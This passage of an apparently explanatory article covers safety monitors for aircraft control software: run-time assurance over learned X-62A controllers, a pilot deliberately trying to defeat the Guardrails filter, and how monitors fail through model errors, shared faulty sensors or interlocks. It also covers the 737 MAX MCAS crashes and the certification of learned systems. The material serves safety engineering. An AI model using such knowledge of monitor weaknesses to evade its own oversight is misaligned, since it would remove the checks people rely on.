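The aircraft gets the permitted command closest to the one requested. The constraint limits how fast *h* may fall. If α is 0.5 per second and *h* is 200, *h* may fall by at most 100 per second, and as *h* approaches zero the permitted rate does too, so *h* never becomes negative. (In general, any function of *h* that is zero at zero and always increasing can take the place of αh.)

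In the pull-up example, let *H* be the height, *v* the sink rate and *u* the upward acceleration, and leave out the half-second delay. The height left over after the strongest possible pull-up is

h = H − v²/80

The height changes at the rate −v and the sink rate at the rate −u, so dh/dt = −v + vu/40. While the aircraft is sinking, the constraint becomes

u ≥ 40(1 − αh/v)

With α = 0.5 and a sink rate of 100 metres per second, the filter has the following effect:

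| Height (metres) | *h* (metres) | Smallest permitted upward acceleration (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 325 | 200 | 0 |
| 225 | 100 | 20 |
| 125 | 0 | 40 |

At 225 metres, the filter applies 20 m/s² if the pilot requests no acceleration, but changes nothing if the pilot is already pulling at 30 m/s². A Simplex system with no delay and no margin would not intervene in either case until 125 metres, when it would pull at the full 40 m/s². The filter is gentler but starts to restrict the pilot earlier. Raising α to 2 would delay the first intervention until 175 metres and make it more abrupt.

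The filter also needs at least one permitted command at every point in the safe set. Here the full pull always qualifies, because it keeps *h* constant. The hardest part of the design is usually finding a suitable *h* for a real aircraft, whose control surfaces are limited in how far and how fast they can move.

### Auto GCAS on the F-16

Flying an undamaged aircraft into the ground causes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*. Hard turns can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out, and a pilot can also lose track of which way is up or focus too long on a target. Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to prevent these crashes, and it entered service in late 2014. It is a Simplex system in which the human pilot is the primary controller.

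The computer uses the aircraft's position, its performance and a stored terrain map to predict the path of a recovery. When that path, with some added buffer, meets the ground, the computer rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. It continues the recovery until the aircraft will clear the terrain. Because the computer checks the recovery path rather than the current course, a pilot can dive straight at a mountain without interference as long as there is enough room to escape.

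Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fruits of Labor* reports that a trainee from an allied country lost consciousness in an F-16 on 5 May 2016. According to Hobbs and colleagues, he was flying over Arizona and passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, ordered him by radio three times to recover. At about the moment of the third call, Auto GCAS rolled the aircraft upright and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The trainee regained consciousness during the recovery and pulled harder himself.

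Lockheed Martin credits Auto GCAS with saving 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots. Neither count is dated, so the current total may be higher. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* also reports three F-22s saved. Some saves are easier to credit to the system than others, because a disoriented pilot might have recovered in time without it, while an unconscious one almost certainly would not have.

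An automatic pull-up that comes too early interrupts the mission and can itself be dangerous. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To define "too early", the designers used a 1995 study in which pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds and angles and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Based on the results, the designers decided that an activation is not a nuisance if waiting another 1.5 seconds would have left too little room to recover.

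In the pull-up example, the aircraft descends 150 metres in that time. The system therefore has to activate between 325 and 175 metres, and the margins for map errors, sensor errors and slow responses all have to fit within that range. Pilots can also select a setting with smaller buffers for low flying, which gives less protection than the normal setting.

The designers ranked their requirements in the order "do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions". Auto GCAS therefore stays inactive during landing and aerial refuelling. It also stays inactive when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow, or when a system it depends on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off. This ranking allows some crashes that a more aggressive system might prevent, but it was probably the right choice, because Hobbs and colleagues report that it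 was critical to getting the system accepted.

Flight tests of Auto GCAS before its introduction included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Even if all of them succeeded, the rule of three would show only that the failure rate was below about one in 530, with 95% confidence. That bound is useful for a safeguard that pilots rarely need, but it would be much less reassuring if the safeguard had to recover the aircraft from a primary controller's errors on every flight.

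### Learned controllers in the X-62A

The X-62A is a two-seat F-16 whose computers can make it handle like other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School had flown it for more than two decades before anyone installed a learned controller. Since the late 1990s it has carried a system of "safety trips", which monitors over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches a limit, the system disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and hands control to a human safety pilot. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that after a trip the situation seems to keep getting worse for a moment before it slowly improves.

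The learned controllers came from Air Combat Evolution, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA. They began in simulation, and in August 2020 the winner of a contest between AI programs beat an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulated dogfight. DARPA had planned to fly small-scale aircraft next, but the X-62A let it skip that stage. In December 2022, four teams loaded their programs into the aircraft and flew them against simulated opponents, with a safety pilot on board (DARPA, *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*, 2023). The tests found no major problems, but the aircraft behaved differently from the simulation in some respects. AFRL, which was testing its own AI programs at the same time, counts 12 AI-piloted flights that month.

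The engineers then changed the software repeatedly between flights, sometimes within a day. Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 flights. Nobody could have certified each version by conventional means. The school left the safety trips that limited the danger unchanged, so it did not have to retest them after every update. Gray called the learned controllers "completely unproven robots" but said that every test was low risk, meaning no riskier than ordinary F-16 flying.

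In September 2023, the AI flew the X-62A against an F-16 with a human pilot. The teams began with defensive manoeuvres and worked up to nose-to-nose attacks, in which the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. Defense News (2024) reports that two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor it and switch between AI programs, and that they never had to take over.

These flights showed that a learned controller could fly a full-sized fighter through violent manoeuvres, and that the safeguards around it made the tests safe enough to conduct. They provide less evidence about the controller on its own. The automatic safety trips are separate from the pilots' switch, so they could have intervened even though nobody used the switch. Even 21 flights without any intervention would show only that the rate was below about one in seven flights. Combining the flights is also questionable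 because the software kept changing, and a flight without intervention under one version is weak evidence about the next.

Officials declined to say how many dogfights the AI won, citing national security. Breaking Defense's *In a ‘world first,’ DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports Colonel James Valpiani, the school's commandant, as saying that no route existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that the aircraft had not used real-world sensors, faced uncooperative opponents or flown missions other than air-to-air combat.

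Two later projects addressed some of this. In 2025, students at the school and engineers from Lockheed Martin trained AI programs to evade missiles in a project called Have Remy. According to Aerospace America, they used simplified simulations with randomised conditions and then flew the programs on the X-62A. Randomising the conditions makes it harder for a program to depend on a fault in one simulator, as Feldt's braking programs did. Lockheed Martin said its engineers could test an update in hours and send it to the aircraft in the field (The Aviationist, 2026).

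In April 2026, an AI program flying the X-62A with live data from an infrared sensor completed 27 intercepts of a T-38 jet over eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). This closes the gap in testing with real sensors, at least for one sensor and one type of target. Even if every attempt succeeded, 27 intercepts would still be compatible with a failure rate of one in ten. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* describes parallel tests that month, which added an AI program from another supplier and stricter rules to keep AI programs within user-set limits.

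### Guardrails, and a pilot who tried to defeat it

The safety trips end a test whenever they act. A filter could instead let the flight continue along the edge of the permitted range. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of one on the X-62A over five flights in September 2024. A human pilot took the place of an AI and deliberately tried to break the limits.

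Their system, Guardrails, uses barrier functions but does not solve an optimisation problem, because the calculation becomes too heavy for a realistic aircraft model. It simulates a level turn of up to 180 degrees as the backup manoeuvre and finds the smallest safety margin, *h*, along the way. It then blends the pilot's command with the backup's:

command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup's command, where λ = e^(−βh)

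Far from a limit, *h* is large, λ is close to zero and the pilot has full control. At the edge of the safe set, *h* is zero and the backup has full control. The constant β determines how late and how sharply control shifts between them. For g-force limits, Guardrails simply caps the command.

Singletary and colleagues report success on all 14 test points. The aircraft stayed between an 18,700-foot floor and a 22,700-foot ceiling while the pilot tried to push through both. It also stayed out of forbidden airspace when the pilot banked towards the boundary. The measured g-force exceeded its 4 g limit several times, though only by fractions of a g. Guardrails had kept the *command* within the limit, but the team's model treated the aircraft's response as a simple lag that never overshoots, and the real response was more complicated.

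Two other effects are more instructive than the overshoot. Near the altitude floor, the aircraft bobbed as control passed back and forth between the pilot and the backup. Blending in the backup more forcefully would reduce this, but the team wanted the pilot to keep some authority. In some tests the aircraft also lost speed rapidly. Guardrails did not control airspeed, and no limit in the tests covered it, so the system could meet every requirement while the aircraft slowed.

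*Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a simulation of such a filter over a learned controller. A neural network trained by reinforcement learning flew a simulated X-62A straight and level towards another aircraft, and the filter steered it away. This was an easy test of the filter, because the network was only trying to hold its course. The pilot in the Guardrails flights provided a harder test, although a learned controller might find weaknesses that a human would not think to look for.

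### Whether a monitor makes flaws harmless

Hobbs and colleagues show mathematically that a correctly designed run-time assurance mechanism keeps the system safe for all time, whatever the primary controller does. They also write that run-time assurance should add to confidence in a primary controller and cannot replace it. The guarantee applies only to a mathematical model, and a real monitor sometimes fails.

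AFRL says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of the crashes it was built for. Suppose a learned controller dived at the ground once in 1,000 flights and a monitor caught 98% of the dives. The aircraft would crash once in 50,000 flights, which is far too often for an airliner. The monitor would make crashes fifty times rarer, but the crash rate would still depend on the controller's flaws. If a software update made the dives ten times as common, crashes would become ten times as common too.

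An error in the monitor's model of the aircraft can remove most of the protection. Suppose the monitor in the pull-up example acts at 200 metres, which leaves a 25-metre margin. If ice or damage reduces the upward acceleration from 40 to 30 m/s², the recovery needs 217 metres, and the aircraft hits the ground while sinking at about 32 metres per second. Engineers can guard against this by assuming a range of possible responses and requiring the recovery to work for all of them. The monitor must then act earlier, which causes more nuisance activations, and recovery is still not guaranteed if the real aircraft's response falls outside the range.

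Bad measurements have a similar effect. An altimeter that reads 50 metres too high would make the same monitor act at a true height of 150 metres. AFRL explains that Auto GCAS depends on satellite navigation and its terrain map. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a faulty navigation unit could even lead the system to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks its inputs and shuts itself off when they look wrong. This prevents a harmful recovery but leaves the pilot with no protection until the fault clears.

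A monitor cannot detect every hazard. AFRL also developed a version of Auto GCAS that prevents collisions between fighters, and it worked in flight tests in 2017. In service, the aircraft would need to exchange their positions over a fast, encrypted data link, and AFRL did not have a suitable one. At the time, mid-air collisions accounted for about 24% of F-16 losses.

A monitor adds almost no protection when the same fault feeds wrong data to both it and the primary controller, as with the shared speed sensor in the braking example. One navigation error could send the aircraft towards a mountain and also make the monitor's map show a valley there. A separate sensor for the monitor reduces this risk, as does a human safety pilot, but people react slowly. If the 1,200 miles per hour in the X-62A dogfights was the closing speed, the two aircraft would have closed a 2,000-foot gap in little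 more than a second.

The backup may also have no safe option. An aircraft cannot stop as a car can, and an insulin pump cannot take back a dose it has already given. Two dangers can also arise together and require opposite responses. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of an aircraft heading towards both the ground and forbidden airspace. One experimental design deals with the most urgent threat first, as a pilot would, so it might avoid the ground by entering the forbidden airspace. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs much more to build and verify, and such a manoeuvre may not exist.

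Intervening is sometimes more dangerous than doing nothing. A 5 g pull while the aircraft is connected to a tanker could kill both crews, so Auto GCAS has to be inactive during refuelling, even close to the ground. While such an interlock is active, Auto GCAS can't protect the aircraft from the primary controller's flaws. Someone also has to foresee each situation that needs an interlock.

Test teams add other protections because of these limits. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (2022), a hazard analysis for flying a neural network in formation with another aircraft, assumed a run-time monitor but also required clear weather, a planned scenario, a simulation of that scenario beforehand and a safety pilot ready to take over. The X-62A's low-risk record was achieved with a similar combination of protections, so an operator who kept only the monitor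 could not rely on that record.

### When to leave it out

A monitor adds parts that can fail, software that engineers must verify and another target for hackers. Hobbs and colleagues advise against using one if a simple controller can do the job, if ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or if engineers can verify the primary controller exhaustively. They also consider a monitor unnecessary when a failure would endanger neither people nor the mission.

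They recommend considering it when the task is critical, only a complex or learned controller can perform it, and conventional methods cannot certify that controller. AI dogfighting fits this description. For many other tasks, engineers should first check whether a learned controller is necessary. An aircraft that only has to hold its height and heading can use a conventional autopilot, and engineers can verify that autopilot instead of building a second system to guard against a neural network.

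## Boeing 737 MAX: a hazard seen in the simulator before certification

Whereas Auto GCAS backs up a human pilot, the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner that entered service in 2017, relied on its pilots to counter software acting on a faulty sensor. That software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down in response to a single sensor, with no other safeguard if the sensor was wrong. False readings led to two crashes less than five months apart that killed 346 people. In 2012, a Boeing test pilot had tried to stop such a failure in a simulator and had reacted too slowly.

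Much of what is known about Boeing's decisions comes from the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The report draws on about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. The committee's Democratic staff wrote it, and their judgements are severe, but they quote the engineers' emails and Boeing's test records directly.

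### How MCAS moved the stabiliser

Boeing made the MAX by putting larger, more efficient engines on an existing 737. The old engines hung close to the ground, so Boeing mounted the new ones further forward and higher up. This changed how the aircraft handled at a high angle of attack, which is the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the angle grows too large, the wing stalls and loses lift. With the nose already high, thrust from the new engines tended to push it higher still. Pilots also noticed that the control column's resistance slackened as they pulled back during the wind-up turn, a fast test manoeuvre at a high angle of attack. FAA rules require the resistance to change smoothly. Boeing first considered small metal vanes on the wings, which did not solve the problem, and then added MCAS.

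A pilot normally raises or lowers the nose with the column, which moves hinged surfaces on the tail called elevators. MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the larger surface that carries the elevators. If the stabiliser moves far enough it can overpower the elevators, and pulling back on the column no longer raises the nose. MCAS worked in three steps:

1. It read the angle of attack from one of two sensors, mounted on either side of the nose, and used the other sensor on the next flight.
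2. If the reading passed a threshold while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, it moved the stabiliser to push the nose down.
3. If the reading stayed high, it could reset and push again.

A sensor that wrongly showed a high angle would therefore make MCAS push the nose down repeatedly. To stop it, the pilots had to recognise a "runaway stabiliser", cut the power to the stabiliser's motor with two switches and then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

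### A fourfold increase in authority

The first version of MCAS could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. It acted only at high speed, and only when both the g-force and the angle of attack were high, which rarely happens in airline flying. In March 2016, a year before certification, test pilots found that the MAX also handled badly near a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, because the stabiliser has to move further in slower air to have the same effect. Boeing later told airlines that MCAS was triggered when the angle of attack exceeded a threshold that depended on airspeed and altitude. A single false angle-of-attack reading could now set off MCAS soon after take-off.

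Such readings were foreseeable. The House committee cites Bloomberg's count of at least 140 cases since the early 1990s in which birds or ground equipment damaged these sensors on US aircraft.

After the crashes, an international panel of regulators reviewed the aircraft's certification for the FAA. In the panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), the chairman wrote that MCAS had gone from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". He also questioned whether anyone had properly considered the effects of modifying software designed for fast turns for use in slow flight.

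Boeing had already built a safer version of MCAS for the US Air Force's KC-46 tanker. That version takes readings from at least two sensors, moves the stabiliser only once per activation and has limited power to push the nose down. Pilots can switch it off by pulling back on the stick. The later 737 MAX version lacked these protections, just as the Therac-25 lacked protections that the earlier Therac-20 had.

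### Ten seconds in the simulator

In late 2012, two Boeing test pilots each faced a runaway stabiliser during a wind-up turn in a simulator. One, helped by good teamwork, recognised the problem and reacted in about four seconds. The other took more than ten seconds to reach the cutout switches and judged the result "catastrophic", because by then he could not stop the aircraft from going too fast.

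On 1 November, an engineer asked the pilots whether Boeing could assume that trained pilots would respond quickly and rate this failure "hazardous", or should raise the rating to "catastrophic" because some pilots would not recognise the problem in time. The rating mattered because no single failure in a large passenger aircraft is allowed to be catastrophic. Boeing chose "hazardous", on the condition that pilots were trained to recognise the runaway and worked as a team. Its hazard assessment did not require a second sensor.

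The test involved a fast turn, whereas both later crashes followed repeated activations soon after take-off, with false warnings going off in the cockpit. Two pilots are also a very small sample. But if only one pilot in 100 were too slow, the chance of finding one among two would be about 2%. The result was reason enough to test more pilots, which would have cost little.

Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, later said he had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if the pilots did not intervene. Many other failures are also catastrophic without intervention, but in this case a professional test pilot had tried to intervene and failed.

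Boeing's assumption of a four-second response followed FAA guidance. The international review found no studies to support that guidance, according to the House committee, and noted that pilots in real accidents can take much longer. The NTSB also found that a failed angle-of-attack sensor triggers several warnings along with MCAS, which Boeing's simulator tests had not included. Boeing's pilots therefore faced an easier problem than airline crews would.

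### Where the warnings stopped

Boeing's engineers raised most of the right questions before the first crash. The House committee traced what happened to them:

| Date | Finding or question | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2012 | A test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond | Six internal documents repeated the finding between 2015 and 2018; Boeing has no record of sending any of them to the FAA |
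| December 2015 | An engineer asked whether one failed sensor could affect MCAS | Boeing kept the single sensor |
| June 2016 | In a test flight, MCAS kept undoing the pilot's adjustments to the stabiliser | A colleague doubted that this was a safety issue, except that a pilot fighting MCAS could end up with the stabiliser badly out of position |
| June 2016 | An engineer asked what MCAS would do with a faulty reading | A colleague replied, wrongly, that it would shut down immediately |
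| August 2017 | The alert for disagreeing sensors did not work on more than 80% of MAXs | Boeing postponed the repair until 2020 and did not acknowledge the fault publicly until after the first crash |

The engineer who asked about the single sensor was an authorised representative, a Boeing employee who does certification work on the FAA's behalf. At least four such representatives prepared, approved or received the documents that mentioned the ten-second response. They were well placed to tell the FAA, but no rule specifically required them to. When he approved MCAS, Teal did not know about the test, the single sensor or the repeated activations. He learned of the test in 2020, while preparing for his interview with the committee.

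At a meeting on 22 June 2016, participants considered whether a false reading could make MCAS move the stabiliser, and concluded that Boeing did not need to redesign MCAS. Boeing has since said that its experts and pilots expected crews to manage the condition with well-understood techniques. They also judged repeated activations to be no worse than a single one, but did not record their reasoning in the formal certification documents.

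The formal safety analysis did not catch the problem either. Boeing finished its study of single and multiple failures before it gave MCAS more authority, and did not repeat the study afterwards. In the study, engineers listed a false reading from one sensor but relied on their judgement instead of analysing it. A table of hazards still contained the old limits on how far MCAS could move the stabiliser, so anyone reviewing these documents would have assessed a weaker system than the one in the aircraft.

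Boeing denies hiding MCAS from the FAA. It says it told regulators many times that MCAS now operated at low speeds, and that FAA staff saw the expanded version in flight tests. The committee accepts that some communications included the new speed range. But different groups within the FAA received different pieces of the information. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the panel concluded the FAA knew too little about MCAS, and was too little involved, to assess Boeing's plans properly. The panel also found "undue pressures" on Boeing employees who did certification work.

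Boeing's choices made the change harder to notice. In 2013, a group of employees decided to present MCAS to outsiders as an addition to speed trim, an existing function that also moves the stabiliser, because they worried that emphasising it as new could mean "greater certification and training impact". On 30 March 2016, a few hours after managers approved the expanded version, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual, describing it as working far outside normal flight. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the expansion, and the committee could not establish whether Forkner did.

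Boeing was relying on pilots as the only protection against a false reading, but most of them did not know that MCAS existed. The change to the manual therefore weakened that protection. Boeing's chief executive later said that the company had wanted to give pilots only the information they would find useful.

### Repeated activation in two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air mechanic in Bali fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to the left side of a MAX. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS pushed the nose down. A third pilot, travelling in the cockpit as a passenger, recognised what was happening and told the crew to use the cutout switches. They landed safely in Jakarta.

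The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the stabiliser, the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall. The next crew therefore lacked important information about their aircraft. After Lion Air flight 610 took off the following morning, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about six minutes while the pilots tried to raise it. The aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

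Investigators found faults in maintenance as well as in the design. Photographs that the mechanic supplied as evidence of the sensor work showed a different aircraft. The FAA later closed the Florida company that had rebuilt the sensor, after finding that it had not kept proper records or shown that it had suitable equipment and staff. These failures help explain why the reading was false and why the second crew had no warning, but not why one false reading could bring down an airliner.

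When Indonesian investigators tested MCAS in a simulator, the control column became too heavy to move after two activations that the pilot did not counter. The result contradicts Boeing's judgement that repeated activations were no worse than one.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019 with no known technical problems. The left sensor soon began giving false readings, and MCAS activated four times. The aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. A whistleblower has alleged that airline staff opened the maintenance records the day after the crash, when the records should have been sealed, but nobody has established whether they changed anything.

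Some critics blamed inexperienced pilots, although both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s and the Ethiopian captain had more than 5,500. The Ethiopian first officer had only 207, and the captain had reportedly not trained on his airline's MAX simulator. The NTSB found that the crews of the two accident flights and of the Lion Air flight that landed safely each responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. With so many warnings at once, the accident crews did not immediately begin the runaway stabiliser procedure. At a 2019 hearing, John Hamilton, a Boeing chief engineer, acknowledged that MCAS had put the aircraft into an unrecoverable dive when crews did not correct it as the company had expected.

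### Five months between the crashes

After the Lion Air crash, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the runaway stabiliser procedure if a sensor failed, but neither mentioned MCAS. The FAA had deleted MCAS from a draft because it thought an unfamiliar name might confuse crews in an emergency. Boeing described MCAS to airlines a few days later, after many had asked for more information. Mica Endsley, a human factors specialist and former chief scientist of the US Air Force, told the committee that the original instructions listed many possible symptoms but gave pilots no clear way to identify an MCAS failure.

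In December 2018, the FAA estimated that if Boeing never repaired MCAS, a fleet of 4,800 aircraft would have more than 15 crashes over about 30 years, or roughly one every two years, even with the new instructions. The agency expected Boeing to have a repair by July 2019 and allowed the MAX to keep flying. The global fleet grew by nearly 150 aircraft between the two crashes.

The estimate was based on only one pilot in 100 responding incorrectly. The NTSB examined three flights on which false readings triggered MCAS, and two of them crashed. If the assumption had been right, the chance of two or more crashes in three such flights would have been about 3 in 10,000. Crews may have handled other false activations without reporting them, which would make the record look worse than it was. But there was still reason to doubt the figure, because the crew that survived had a third pilot to help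 and Boeing's test pilot had responded slowly in the simulator. The people who prepared the estimate may not have known about that test, since Boeing had apparently never told the FAA about it.

### The 2020 redesign

Regulators grounded the MAX worldwide after the second crash, which removed the last condition for harm: no passengers were exposed. The FAA's other task was to make the aircraft safe to fly again. The FAA's summary of its review, first issued in August 2020, listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated commands as the second. The approved redesign made three main changes to MCAS:

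| Change | Condition for harm that it removes or reduces | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS compares both sensors and does not act if they disagree | The trigger: one false reading is no longer enough | Both sensors could be wrong in the same way |
| MCAS activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes high | Excessive authority: repeated pushes cannot build up | A single activation can still be wrong |
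| Pilots can always overcome MCAS by pulling back on the control column | Excessive authority and the lack of an effective safeguard | Pilots still have to react, but do not first have to identify the cause |

The third change gives the broadest protection because it limits the harm from any false activation, including one caused by an undiscovered fault. Comparing the sensors prevents the failure seen in both accidents but does not protect against faults elsewhere in MCAS. All three changes make the MAX more like the tanker Boeing had already built.

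The redesign took much longer than Boeing expected. In November 2018, a Boeing official told American Airlines pilots that the software might be ready in about six weeks. FAA pilots flew the revised aircraft in the summer of 2020. That September, Good Morning America reported that airline crews and regulators from the United States, Canada, Brazil and the European Union were meeting in London to review the proposed pilot training. The fleet was grounded for twenty months, according to Up in the Sky's *FAA buigt zich over nieuw Boeing-type* (2025).

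Some criticisms also apply to the redesigned aircraft. Comparing two sensors can show that one is wrong, but not which one. Switching MCAS off is a safe response when they disagree, but the pilots may still face a false stall warning and conflicting instruments. The redesign reduced the danger from MCAS more than it reduced the confusion that had delayed the crews' response.

After the Lion Air crash, both Boeing and the FAA reviewed how they had approved MCAS, and neither found that Boeing had broken any rule. The committee took this as evidence that the rules were inadequate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review also warned that a complex aircraft can comply with every regulation and still be unsafe. It recommended designs that remove hazards or reduce their effects without relying mainly on pilots. This is better than just assuming a longer reaction time, because some pilots will always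 react more slowly than assumed.

### The sensor requirement in 2026

Khaleej Times' *US regulator certifies Boeing's 737 MAX 10, clearing way for deliveries* (2026) reports that the FAA approved the smaller MAX 7 in August 2026. The FAA approved the larger MAX 10 on 20 October, after requiring an enhanced angle-of-attack system. CAPA's *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10, deliveries to commence* (2026) links this requirement to NTSB recommendations and to a 2020 law on aircraft certification.

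The MAX 10's approval also set deadlines for improvements to other 737s. AVweb's *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10* explains that newly certificated aircraft must have the improvements from October 2027, and existing MAXs by October 2029. The later deadline is almost eleven years after the Lion Air crash. The improvements include a system for dealing with false angle-of-attack readings and a way for pilots to silence stall and overspeed warnings. They address the cockpit confusion that the 2020 redesign left largely in place.

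## Aviation rules: approving learned software and recalling an A320 update

MCAS did what its requirements specified, so checking its code against them would not have prevented either 737 MAX crash. Regulators still approve flight software mainly by this kind of check, because it catches programming errors well. It works poorly for trained models, and Europe's aviation regulator is drafting separate rules for them. Conventional software can also pass approval with a serious flaw, as Airbus appears to have found in 2025 after an update to the A320. Airlines reinstalled an older approved version on most of the affected aircraft within days.

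### From requirement to code to test

Developers begin with a written list of what the software must do. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* explains that they must connect the software's behaviour to these requirements and show by testing that it meets each one. They also test it with failed equipment, invalid inputs and degraded sensor data. The links should run in both directions, so reviewers can spot requirements that haven't been implemented and code that no requirement calls for.

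The usual standard for this work is DO-178C, which the American standards body RTCA issued in 2011. The worst effect that an error could have determines how much developers must do:

| Level | Worst effect of an error | Objectives to meet | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Every condition, shown to change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision, with both outcomes |
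| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No set amount of the code |

Suppose a requirement calls for a warning when an aircraft is below 1,000 feet *and* its wheels are up, but the programmer types "or" instead of "and". At Level C, one test with the aircraft low and its wheels up runs every statement, and the faulty program correctly sounds the warning. Level B also requires a test in which the warning stays off. If the tester chooses an aircraft that is high with its wheels down, the program passes again. Level A requires tests in which only one condition changes at a time. In one of these, the aircraft is low with its wheels down, and the tester finds the error because the faulty program sounds a false warning.

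None of this produces a failure probability, and a wrong requirement can pass every test.

### Why a trained model does not fit

The program that runs a neural network is short. It repeatedly multiplies, adds and replaces negative totals with zero. A single input will usually run every line and take both branches of the program's one real decision, so testers could reach Level A coverage almost immediately, even with a network that nobody had trained. The network's behaviour depends on its adjustable numbers. Each ACAS Xu network had about 13,000 of them, and no engineer could pick out the ones that made it turn away from an intruder on the left.

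Those networks had a table of intended answers to copy. No such table exists for a network that finds runways in camera images, because nobody can define in pixels how a runway looks in every kind of light and weather. Developers supply examples instead, and these partly replace the requirements. If the examples include no wet runways at night, reviewers can't discover the gap by reading the code.

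The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) recognises this difficulty in a paper for a conference of aviation authorities. It writes that engineers may be unable to describe a learned system fully by breaking requirements down into smaller ones, and that they cannot separate a model's behaviour from its data and training. Learned systems are also harder to update. A programmer who changes one line of code can trace the requirements it affects and repeat the relevant tests, but retraining can change all 13,000 numbers at once, which makes earlier test results much less useful.

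Developers can measure a model's errors on images it has not seen, but if it makes none on 3,000 images, they can conclude by the rule of three only that its error rate is probably below one in 1,000. This conclusion also assumes that the images are independent and resemble those the aircraft will encounter in service. 3,000 frames from a few landings amount to far fewer than 3,000 independent tests.

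### EASA's draft rules

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They respond to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act, and EASA intends them first for the areas of aviation that the Act identifies, with others to follow. It classifies AI by how the system and its human user share the work:

| Level | Role of the AI | Where EASA deals with it |
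|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers or analyses information, with no link to a decision | Outside the draft rules |
| 1 | Helps a person to understand information or decide | Draft rules |
| 2 | Decides or acts under human oversight | Draft rules |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention at the time | Concept paper of June 2026 |

A proposed cockpit assistant called FOR-DEC AI is probably at Level 1. It helps a crew organise information and compare options, and its maker says the pilot still makes the decisions. Ryan (2026) reports in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* that it was a finalist in a competition EASA held that September.

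Manufacturers must still define requirements and test against them, but EASA's framework also requires evidence about the data. They must control how they collect, select and label examples, and check that the examples represent the conditions of use. They must also declare an operational domain, the range of conditions the model is designed for, and show that the model performs reliably within it. A research project for EASA studied how to measure whether a data set is complete and whether a model still works on new or slightly altered inputs.

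The declared domain is useful only if someone can tell when the aircraft has left it. This is easy for a limit on height or speed but much harder for a limit such as "images similar to the training data". EASA expects manufacturers to monitor performance in service. This monitoring may catch gradual changes, but it may come too late for a single unfamiliar scene during a landing.

EASA also warns that a human "in the loop" is not enough. The person may trust the system's output too much or too little, and needs training, suitable alerts and a workable way to override the system and recover. The 737 MAX crews lacked several of these. A company could formally meet such a requirement by assigning the task to the pilot, so the rule's effectiveness will depend on whether regulators demand trials with ordinary crews under realistic workload.

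The draft covers models that learn from examples with known answers and models that look for patterns in unlabelled data. It leaves generative AI and reinforcement learning for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. A blog, 120magl's *Christmas Challenge*, says the draft also excludes systems whose failure could be catastrophic and systems that keep learning in service. Both exclusions would be sensible, because tests on sample data cannot support a failure rate of one in a billion, and a system that keeps learning may no longer be the one the regulator approved.

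### Reinforcement learning and the status of the rules

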